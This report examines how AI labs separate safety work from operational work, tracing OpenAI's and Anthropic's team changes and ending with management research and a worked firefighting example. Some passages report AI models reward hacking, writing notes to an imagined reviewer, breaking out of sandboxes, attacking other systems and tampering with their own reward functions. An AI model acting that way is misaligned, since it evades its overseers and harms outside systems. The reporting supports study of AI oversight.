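# Separating AI safety work from operational work in AI labs

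## What separating safety work from operational work means

An AI lab (a company that trains large AI models) has to decide who does its safety work. It can hire people who do only that, or leave it to the people who train the models, release them to customers and keep them running. It can also divide the work between the two groups, and an organisation chart won't show every way of doing so.

Suppose an engineer at such a lab is responsible for launching a new model on Thursday and for finishing a monitoring tool. The tool, which is half built, will watch what the model does on the company's network and raise an alarm if it tries to access systems outside its task. On Tuesday afternoon, the service that runs the current model stops responding to customers. She works on the outage through most of Wednesday, then spends the rest of the week on the launch, and makes no progress on the tool.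 Nobody decided to drop it, and nobody complains, because customers don't notice a missing alarm the way they notice an outage.

Her employer could change this in several ways. It could separate the jobs by giving the tool to someone who has no launch to run. It could separate her time by leaving the tool with her and reserving two days a week for it, which no manager may take for anything else. It could separate reporting lines by putting her under a manager whose promotion does not depend on the launch. Or it could separate the power to stop work by ruling that the model does not ship until the tool works, and giving somebody the authority to enforce that rule. A lab can adopt any one of these measures without the others.

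### The kinds of work

Operational work means training, shipping and running models and products on a schedule, including the day-to-day management this requires. Safety work means work to prevent or limit harm from models. It includes evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), safeguards, monitoring, containment, model security, and alignment research (how to make a model behave as its makers intend). The two can look alike to the engineer. If Tuesday's alert had come from a model probing a network outside its test environment, she would have lost the same two days to safety work.

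Safety work has its own emergencies, so it includes both firefighting and improvement work. Firefighting is unplanned work on a problem that has already appeared, and it usually ends when the symptom stops. Improvement work is planned work that removes the causes of future problems, and a team can postpone it without immediate harm. Suppose people begin to circulate a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Confirming that it works, judging how much harm it could do and blocking it are all firefighting. Rebuilding the filter to block the whole family of similar prompts is improvement work, and it may take months.

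Both kinds of work appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI laws in California and the European Union. Response teams triage, investigate and contain incidents. After the investigation, OpenAI "takes steps to implement longer-term solutions to address root causes", and it may hold a retrospective "if needed". The company acknowledges legal deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities but gives no deadline for the longer-term solutions.

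*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller example. It concerns training environments, which are automatically scored tasks on which a model learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Some environments have flaws that let the model earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Automated monitors flagged such environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and by spring 2026 the flaws were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the underlying system. Rewards and environments now had to meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production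 mix and reinstated them only after repair.

Deciding flagged cases and rebuilding the system are both safety work, and the same full-time safety team could do either. Separating safety staff from operational staff therefore doesn't by itself protect time for improvement work, because the safety team may still spend every week responding to the latest jailbreak.

### Four things a lab can separate

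The most visible form of separation is to give safety work and operational work to people in different jobs. The work can still overlap. At Anthropic, alignment researchers have safety as their job, but the methods, environments and datasets they develop are used directly to train Claude, the company's model, to be helpful, harmless and honest. A full-time safety team may also still report to the head of research, who has models to deliver. The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that OpenAI had moved safety back under research in July 2026.

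A lab can also set aside time for safety work without changing anyone's job. Protected time means reserving hours, staff or computing power for improvement work and barring managers from diverting them to urgent tasks. During the April freeze, Anthropic asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them. In the same season it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated researchers onto safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer. The engineers and researchers kept their roles but had a different task for some weeks. Exit criteria probably protect the work better than a fixed number of weeks would, because a team that spends the time on other things still has to meet the criteria before it can leave.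 The reassignment was not purely a safety measure, since reliability is largely operational work.

Anthropic later delayed model training to improve safety and security. In December 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the first stage of training for the next model would start in January instead of November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The company had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

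A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's priorities, pay and promotion. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team it set up in 2023 to work on catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and in August 2026 a spokesperson told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff inside existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. Specialists can therefore work within a larger technical team and still answer to a safety chief. How much independence this gives them depends on whom that chief reports to. If it is an executive responsible for shipping a model, the specialists ultimately answer to someone whose work they are supposed to judge.

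Internal audit, a long-established function in large companies, avoids this by bypassing management. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes it as a team that reports directly to the board and evaluates whether the company's handling of risk works. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust what the chief risk officer reports about the size of the risks. Based on the public information Schuett had, the leading labs did not seem to have such a team. These auditors have a fully separate reporting line, but their role is to inform the board, not to halt launches.

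The power to stop work often belongs to people who don't do safety work day to day. OpenAI (2025) gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee consists of directors, and Schuett points out about boards in general that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, knows more than the committee but has less power to stop work. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. This arrangement may not last, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the rulebook in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models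 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Some powers fall between advice and a veto. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Google DeepMind rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. Working teams can also have the power to stop work. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. The company also now runs an automatic classifier during evaluations. When a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, without going through a manager.

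### From training to release

The stage of a model's development at which a safety task arises affects how easily a lab can assign it to separate people. A frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capabilities, is first pretrained to predict very large amounts of text and other data, then trained by reinforcement learning in training environments. The lab then uses the model internally before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar sequence and pairs each stage with a main safety task: containment in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

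During training, staff vet the environments and watch what the model learns from them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. Vetting can look like routine engineering, but Anthropic also tested what can happen without it by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The company's production models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that flawed environments can do serious damage when a lab concentrates them, but it does not measure how much harm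 the smaller share in an ordinary run would cause.

Labs typically plan to evaluate their models during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Schuett writes that a model's developers often run the evaluations during training themselves, while a separate team may test the model again before release with prompts the developers have not seen.

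The next step is deciding whether to release the model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs evaluations to judge whether the model has reached a new tier of risk, examines the safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains with them in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. After release, staff monitor use and investigate incidents. At least every six months, they decide whether the published risk report for the most capable models needs an update.

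Release is the main checkpoint in much of this sequence, but in 2026 labs and governments began to move checks earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that this is because risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described the full version as an aspiration. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic began a voluntary 14-day wait, a shorter form of Amodei's proposal that labs hold back a significantly more capable model for 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

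A separate safety team can review models before release fairly easily, because it receives a finished model, tests it and gives a verdict. During a training run, safety work often means changing code or environments that an operational team owns and is using that day. Separate safety staff need that team's cooperation, and every repair takes time from the training schedule.

### Three positions and three questions

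Advocates of separation argue that people responsible for a launch will postpone safety tasks and interpret unclear results in favour of launching. They want safety staff to have their own jobs, hours and managers, and someone outside the launch team to have the power to stop the launch.

Advocates of integration argue that the people who build a model understand it best and can fix it soonest, while a separate team learns of problems late and writes reports that nobody uses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took this position on the company's 2026 restructuring when he promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported.

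In a mixed arrangement, the teams that run the work have primary responsibility for risk, specialists support and challenge those teams, and auditors check both. Companies, especially banks, call this the three lines model, and Schuett wants AI labs to adopt its third line, internal audit.

People who share the same values can still disagree about separating safety work from operational work, because they make different guesses about how organisations behave. One such guess is whether protected time gets work finished. By Anthropic's own account, it did during the company's freeze, which ended with a rebuilt system. But a month without changes also delays other people's work, and if that work returns in a rush, the next improvement project may lose the time that the last one gained.

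It is hard to tell whether independence changes decisions. Schuett argues that a pause costs a lab so much that the people involved have strong incentives to find their safeguards adequate. That is a reason to expect bias, but an independent reviewer might still reach the same verdict, or reach a different one and fail to persuade the lab. The best evidence would be cases in which a lab would have gone ahead but stopped because an independent body objected, and outsiders can rarely identify these. For example, OpenAI slowed work on a model in early August 2026, shortly after the reported breakup of its Preparedness team at the end of July, but as TNW noted, the company has not said who made the decision.

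Separating safety work from operational work can put a boundary between the person who notices a fault and the person who can fix it. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that many of those goals need people to coordinate across departments and reporting lines. People may also receive a warning and not act on it. When Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In August 2026 the company was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

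## How AI labs have organised safety work since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had full-time safety staff since 2023, so safety and operational jobs there have been at least partly separate. Other kinds of separation have changed more. OpenAI has repeatedly broken up safety teams and changed whom the remaining staff report to. Anthropic's main published changes are to who approves a model and on what grounds.

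### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2025

By December 2023, OpenAI had divided its safety work roughly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems worked on misuse of models and products already in use, and Superalignment researched the safety of future models far more capable than any person, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A third team, Preparedness, tracked catastrophic risks from the most advanced models of the day. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had also promised to reserve a fifth of its computing power for Superalignment.

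OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into its wider research teams. They could continue their safety research there, but they no longer had a team of their own to argue for staff and computing power.

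Less than ten days later, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, which was to make recommendations to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman initially led it, alongside three other directors. Its members also included five technical managers, among them the heads of Preparedness, security and research, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Some members were therefore reviewing their own work. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman had left it. The committee, which can now delay a major release, thus gained a separate reporting line about four months after it was formed.

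In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

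Another OpenAI team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor. According to the article, OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had left the company by August.

OpenAI's Preparedness team outlasted the other three teams, but its leadership kept changing. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a team building healthcare applications.

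With that second change of manager, OpenAI also reorganised the work. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that several teams now shared preparedness work, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The company put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that judges test results and advises leadership on releases. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, and its leaders were to rotate after one-year terms.

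### The move into research and the Preparedness dispute

OpenAI made Preparedness a distinct post again in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it. Five months later, Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which cites a report in *Wired*. Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

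The reorganisation kept the safety jobs but put safety and research under the same executive. A dispute between a safety team and a research team would now reach that executive before the rest of the company's leadership. Glaese may be better placed than a head of safety to make a research team change its plans, but she also has to deliver research results. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

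A few weeks later, OpenAI reportedly broke up Preparedness, which the company denies. Not long before, its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In both the reported account and OpenAI's, senior staff lead the work by subject. OpenAI said these leaders all worked under Jain, who would have reported to Glaese if July's structure was still in place.

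The disagreement is about whether these people still form a Preparedness team. In its original article, TNW argued that after the change no single team had a complete overview. It also reported that Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI confirmed in its reply that the subject leaders had a common manager, but did not say whether they had shared staff, a budget or a leader below Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article.

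The 2025 reorganisation complicates both accounts. OpenAI had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams, so some of what looked new in July 2026 may have been an older practice. For the same reason, the continued existence of a team called Preparedness would be weak evidence of who did the testing. It would be more useful to know whether someone below the head of safety still has to compare risks across subjects. A model might fall below the danger level in both biology and cybersecurity when each subject's leader assesses it alone, yet pose a larger risk because it can combine the two skills. The Safety Advisory Group could catch this, but only if the subject leaders' reports contain enough information.

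### Dismissals and outside assessors at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and protect open discussion of safety, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. Kommersant reported that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

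The public record does not establish whether the dismissals were fair, but the dismissals show why reporting lines matter even when no launch is in dispute. The company's research leaders explained the decision in a note, while the researchers appealed to committees outside the normal management chain. Those committees may have the power to question a release but not to decide who keeps a job.

David Robinson also resigned that autumn, and in *The Atlantic* he cited the company's culture and unsafe approaches to developing AI. Kommersant called him the head of OpenAI's safety department, while India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* called him its safety lead. OpenAI had named Jain head of safety in August, so Robinson's departure does not by itself mean that the top safety job changed hands.

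On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

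The assessors work for a separate employer, so they have more distance from OpenAI's managers than any internal team. They have less access than Altman suggested when he promised "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The agreements, as described, let the assessors investigate and publish, but not block a release.

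### Anthropic's safety groups and the Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has separate groups for alignment, safeguards against misuse, and the security of its systems and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It also borrows people from operational teams when the specialists cannot do all the work, as it did during the freeze of April 2026.

Anthropic did so again in the autumn, when it moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over several months, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Most came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), which would otherwise have been preparing and running the next model. The move will have separated safety jobs from operational ones if the employees stay in their new roles once training starts, but will only have protected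 some of their time for safety work if they go back.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and other staff comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can proceed. The approval procedure has no rule for disagreements between them. The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and monitors whether the work has enough resources.

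This officer may also have duties other than safety. In October 2024, co-founder Jared Kaplan, already chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, chief technology officer Sam McCandlish, according to the website AI Productivity. Kaplan was still chief science officer in November 2026, responsible for technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). He is the last Responsible Scaling Officer this report could confirm, but it could not confirm that he still held the post in December 2026, because the profile does not mention the post and the policy does not name its holder.

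If Kaplan still holds the post, both people who approve a model also help run the company that makes it. He would bring technical knowledge that an outsider might lack, and his seniority should make him hard for a product manager to ignore. But he would be judging work that his own research organisation contributed to. Although the post gives a named person the power to stop work, it does not separate that person's job from operational work.

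Anthropic has placed some checks on the two decision-makers. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees receive the final Risk Report without redactions, which gives people outside the approval process a chance to notice weak arguments.

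The board usually learns of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. The exception is when Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry but argues that its own model adds little to that risk because other companies' models already pose it. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the kind of case in which a company under competitive pressure would find it easiest to excuse itself.

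In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic does not need their consent to proceed.

Anthropic has also changed its commitments on when to pause. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay a highly capable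 model when it has a significant lead, or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other circumstances it may still pause but has not committed to doing so.

A rule fixed in advance limits the discretion of the people responsible for a launch. Under the old rule, somebody at Anthropic still had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, the company must also judge how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are. This gives the two approvers more discretion, which they could use to respond sensibly to a situation nobody foresaw or to find reasons to continue.

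Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said in October that the company had held back its model Mythos for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced that it had also paused general release of new advanced models. The company delayed its next training run as a precaution, not in response to a particular security or safety problem, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions had a commercial cost, but they do not show whether an independent objection would prevail, because the chief executive supported them.

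They are also difficult to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But the post accepts that there probably was a delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Outside scrutiny may improve, since Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants legislation that would give such evaluators access similar to an employee's and let the authorities halt training or release when a model fails safety standards.

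### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has separated research on future systems from safety work on current products. In 2024, its safety researchers described an AI safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. One of its groups worked on the risks of AGI, and another, Gemini Safety, worked on safety training for the current Gemini models. Both groups did safety work as their main job, so the division was between kinds of safety work rather than between safety and the rest of the company.

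Two councils reviewed work across Google DeepMind. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assessed projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, one of the bodies that approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the councils' leaders had other senior jobs. The councils could bring together more views than one officer, but their leaders were not independent of the company's management.

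Meta moved away from a separate team earlier than OpenAI did. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to the group building AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The specialists may have kept much of the same work, but they joined the organisations whose products they were supposed to make safer. Under Meta's 2025 framework for severe risks, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, request more testing or require further safeguards.

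xAI took a different approach in its 2025 risk framework, under which it assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers. An owner makes it clear who should act on a problem, but the title does not settle whether that person works on safety full time, whom they answer to or whether they can stop a launch.

### Arrangements in December 2026

The table shows how companies organised safety work as of December 2026, as far as is known, with a date beside any entry based on an older account. A blank cell means the arrangement is unknown, not that the company lacks one.

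| Company | Dedicated safety team | Whom it answers to | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement; the status of Preparedness as a team is disputed | Saachi Jain, head of safety (August 2026); safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety (July 2026) | Company leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release |
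| Anthropic | Alignment, safeguards and security groups | | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case depends heavily on risks from other companies' models |
| Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment; Gemini Safety (2024) | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment (2024) | |
| Meta | | | A leadership team (2025) |
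| xAI | | | |

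## The case for protected time: urgent work displaces preventive work

People who drop preventive work to deal with an emergency usually mean to return to it. The case for protected time is that many never will, because the skipped work would have prevented some of the next emergencies. The argument comes from studies of manufacturers. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to semiconductors, to explain why companies abandon improvement programmes that have worked elsewhere.

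### Working harder and working smarter

A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how much it produces per hour, which Repenning and Sterman call the capability of the process. When output falls short of its target, a manager who can't hire people or buy machines can close the gap in two ways. One is to make people work harder, through overtime, tighter targets or closer supervision. A 20% longer working week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. The other is to work smarter, by taking time to find out why the process goes wrong and changing it. An hour spent this way can raise the output of every later hour.

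Working smarter takes longer to produce results. People have to find the cause of a problem, then devise, test and introduce a solution, and some attempts fail. Repenning and Sterman estimate that this takes a few months for something fairly simple, such as raising the share of usable parts a machine makes, and several years or more for product development. The gains also fade as machines age and procedures go out of date, and they fade faster where products and staff change quickly. AI labs release new models every few months, so some of their improvements will probably be short-lived.

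Working harder makes sense in an emergency. If a production line stops, a manager gets it running before sending anyone on a course in machine reliability. Once the order has shipped, she ought to give the team back the improvement time it lost. This rarely happened in the companies Repenning and Sterman studied, and working harder became the normal way to meet targets.

In their explanation, staff under pressure first give up breaks and evenings. Once those are gone, they cut into the time for improvement by skipping a maintenance session or leaving software undocumented. Output rises immediately, and the shortcut seems harmless for a while because a machine that misses its maintenance doesn't usually break down the same day. When it does break down, output falls below target again, and the team has even less time for maintenance than before. MIT Sloan's *What is a firefighting trap?* describes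 a similar build-up in office work, where staff invent private workarounds to get jobs done and the undocumented fixes accumulate as new projects start.

Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap. It consists of two feedback loops. In the shortcuts loop, a shortfall leads people to cut improvement work, which quickly reduces the shortfall. In the reinvestment loop, the same cut gradually lowers capability, which causes a larger shortfall and further cuts. The reinvestment loop can also work in a company's favour, since a better process leaves more time for improving it. But the company first has to accept lower output for a while, and in most of the companies studied, the loop reduced capability instead.

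Even without pressure from a manager, people have reasons to prefer fixing faults to preventing them. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of a carmaker's electronics division, Repenning and Sterman (2002) point out that a pile of faulty parts gets in the way, while the cause may be hidden in the equipment. Correcting a fault also brings a quick and fairly certain result. And people want to recover the money they have already spent on a faulty product, even though they can't. In an AI lab, a jailbreak spreading online is similarly hard to ignore, while the weakness in the filter that allowed it is easy to overlook.

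### Why managers blame the workers

Managers might escape the trap if they noticed they were in it. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers' experience usually misleads them, because people tend to look for causes close to their effects. When a machine operator makes faulty parts, the manager can see the operator, but not the poor training or skipped maintenance months earlier that may have caused the faults. The manager therefore concludes that the operator is careless or lazy, and applies pressure.

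In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each person. Each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and takes the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth but doesn't see where the hours came from, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When capability declines and output drops, staff appear to be slacking again, so the manager applies more pressure.

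Staff make this mistake harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping somebody else would have to admit a problem first. Companies that depend on last-minute rescues also tend to promote the rescuers, who then favour people like themselves.

At a company whose new development process had failed, managers said the engineers lacked discipline and saw the process as bureaucratic. The engineers said they had never had time to learn it, and one described most of the team working from seven in the morning until eight at night. Those hours make laziness an unlikely explanation, but the engineers may also have disliked the paperwork, so the interviews behind this account don't fully settle who was right.

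Hidden shortcuts would be a serious problem at an AI lab, because leaders who see only launch dates and closed incidents can't tell a team that has become more efficient from one that has stopped checking its training environments properly. They would also need to know how many hours the team spent on improvement work and what came of it.

### The tipping point

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) uses a simulated company to explain why some teams recover from an emergency and others don't. The company launches one product a year. It designs and tests this year's product while planning next year's, which involves finding out what customers need and checking that the technology works. Good planning prevents design errors later. When this year's product runs into trouble, the company moves people to it from next year's. Next year's product then reaches the design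 stage with less planning and has more errors, so it needs extra people too.

If the simulated company completes 60% of its planning this year, it completes about 75% next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes only 40% this year, it completes about 25% next year and eventually none. The tipping point lies between these two levels, where the share completed stays the same from year to year. Repenning and colleagues tested it by raising the company's workload for one year. The company eventually recovered from a 20% increase but never recovered from a 25% increase, even though its workload returned to normal the following year.

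The more of its staff's hours a company fills with planned projects, the smaller the surprise that will push it past the tipping point into permanent firefighting. Repenning and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some people unassigned.

Only some organisations have a tipping point, and Repenning (2001) works out the conditions for one in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a product involves 100 design tasks. Staff get 20% of them wrong with good planning and 50% wrong with none. They redo the failures until none remain, and some of the repeats fail too, so they end up doing 125 tasks with planning and 200 without. If planning takes as much work as 40 tasks, the total with planning is 165, which is still less than 200.

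A company that can do 210 tasks a year will recover from any emergency, because it can cope even after a year with no planning. One that can do only 150 will slide into permanent firefighting even without an emergency. Between 165 and 200, the company has a tipping point, and whether it recovers or slides into permanent firefighting depends on how much planning it is doing now. If planning took more work than it saved, firefighting would not spread from one project to the next. Protected time therefore matters most to a team that has enough people to do the work when it is planned, but not enough to handle the extra work that skipping planning creates.

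In these simulations, a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce a tipping point. The figures of 20% and 25% depend on the model's settings, so they don't show where a real company's tipping point is. Repenning and colleagues accept that the exact point is hard to find, and suggest looking for symptoms such as illness, staff turnover and round-the-clock working. The simulated company also has to launch on a fixed date, whereas an AI lab can often wait. But delaying one troubled product may add its unfinished work to the next year's workload, so the lab would have to reschedule later launches too.

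Later research studied teams more like those an AI lab might have. *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* uses a model to show that one project can tip into failure on its own when rework overwhelms progress. *Capability Erosion Dynamics* compares two software organisations whose capabilities diverged although they had similar technology and structures. It describes how managers can overload a team while trying in good faith to find the best workload. If the harm from each extra task appears only months later, each one seems manageable when the manager assigns it.

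### A worked example

This example applies the same reasoning to a single team, using invented numbers. The team has ten people and about 400 working hours a week. Each open defect requires 4 hours of urgent work a week until somebody fixes it permanently, which takes 20 hours. Ten new defects appear every week.

If the team has D open defects, firefighting takes 4D hours. Suppose it always deals with fires first and spends whatever time is left on permanent fixes. Next week's backlog will then be:

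D + 10 − (400 − 4D)/20

With 50 open defects, firefighting takes 200 hours and the team fixes ten defects in the other 200, so the backlog stays at 50. With 45, the team has time for 11 fixes and the backlog falls to 44, which frees a little more time the following week. With 55, it has time for only nine and the backlog rises to 56. In both cases, the distance from 50 grows by a fifth each week. A team that starts at 45 clears its backlog in about 13 weeks, and by then a team that starts at 55 has no time for fixes. The two teams have the same number of people, work equally fast and receive the same number of new defects.

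Now suppose the team with 55 open defects reserves 240 hours a week for fixes, whatever else happens. It makes 12 fixes a week, so the backlog falls by two. That leaves only 160 hours for firefighting, enough for 40 defects, so 60 hours of firefighting goes undone in the first week. This shortfall shrinks by 8 hours a week and ends after about eight weeks.

The table compares the two policies from the same starting point, assuming that the protected team makes exactly 12 fixes every week.

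| Weeks elapsed | Open defects, fires first | Hours of fires unattended that week, fires first | Open defects, 240 hours reserved | Hours of fires unattended that week, 240 hours reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 47 | 28 |
| 8 | 71 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| 12 | 95 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
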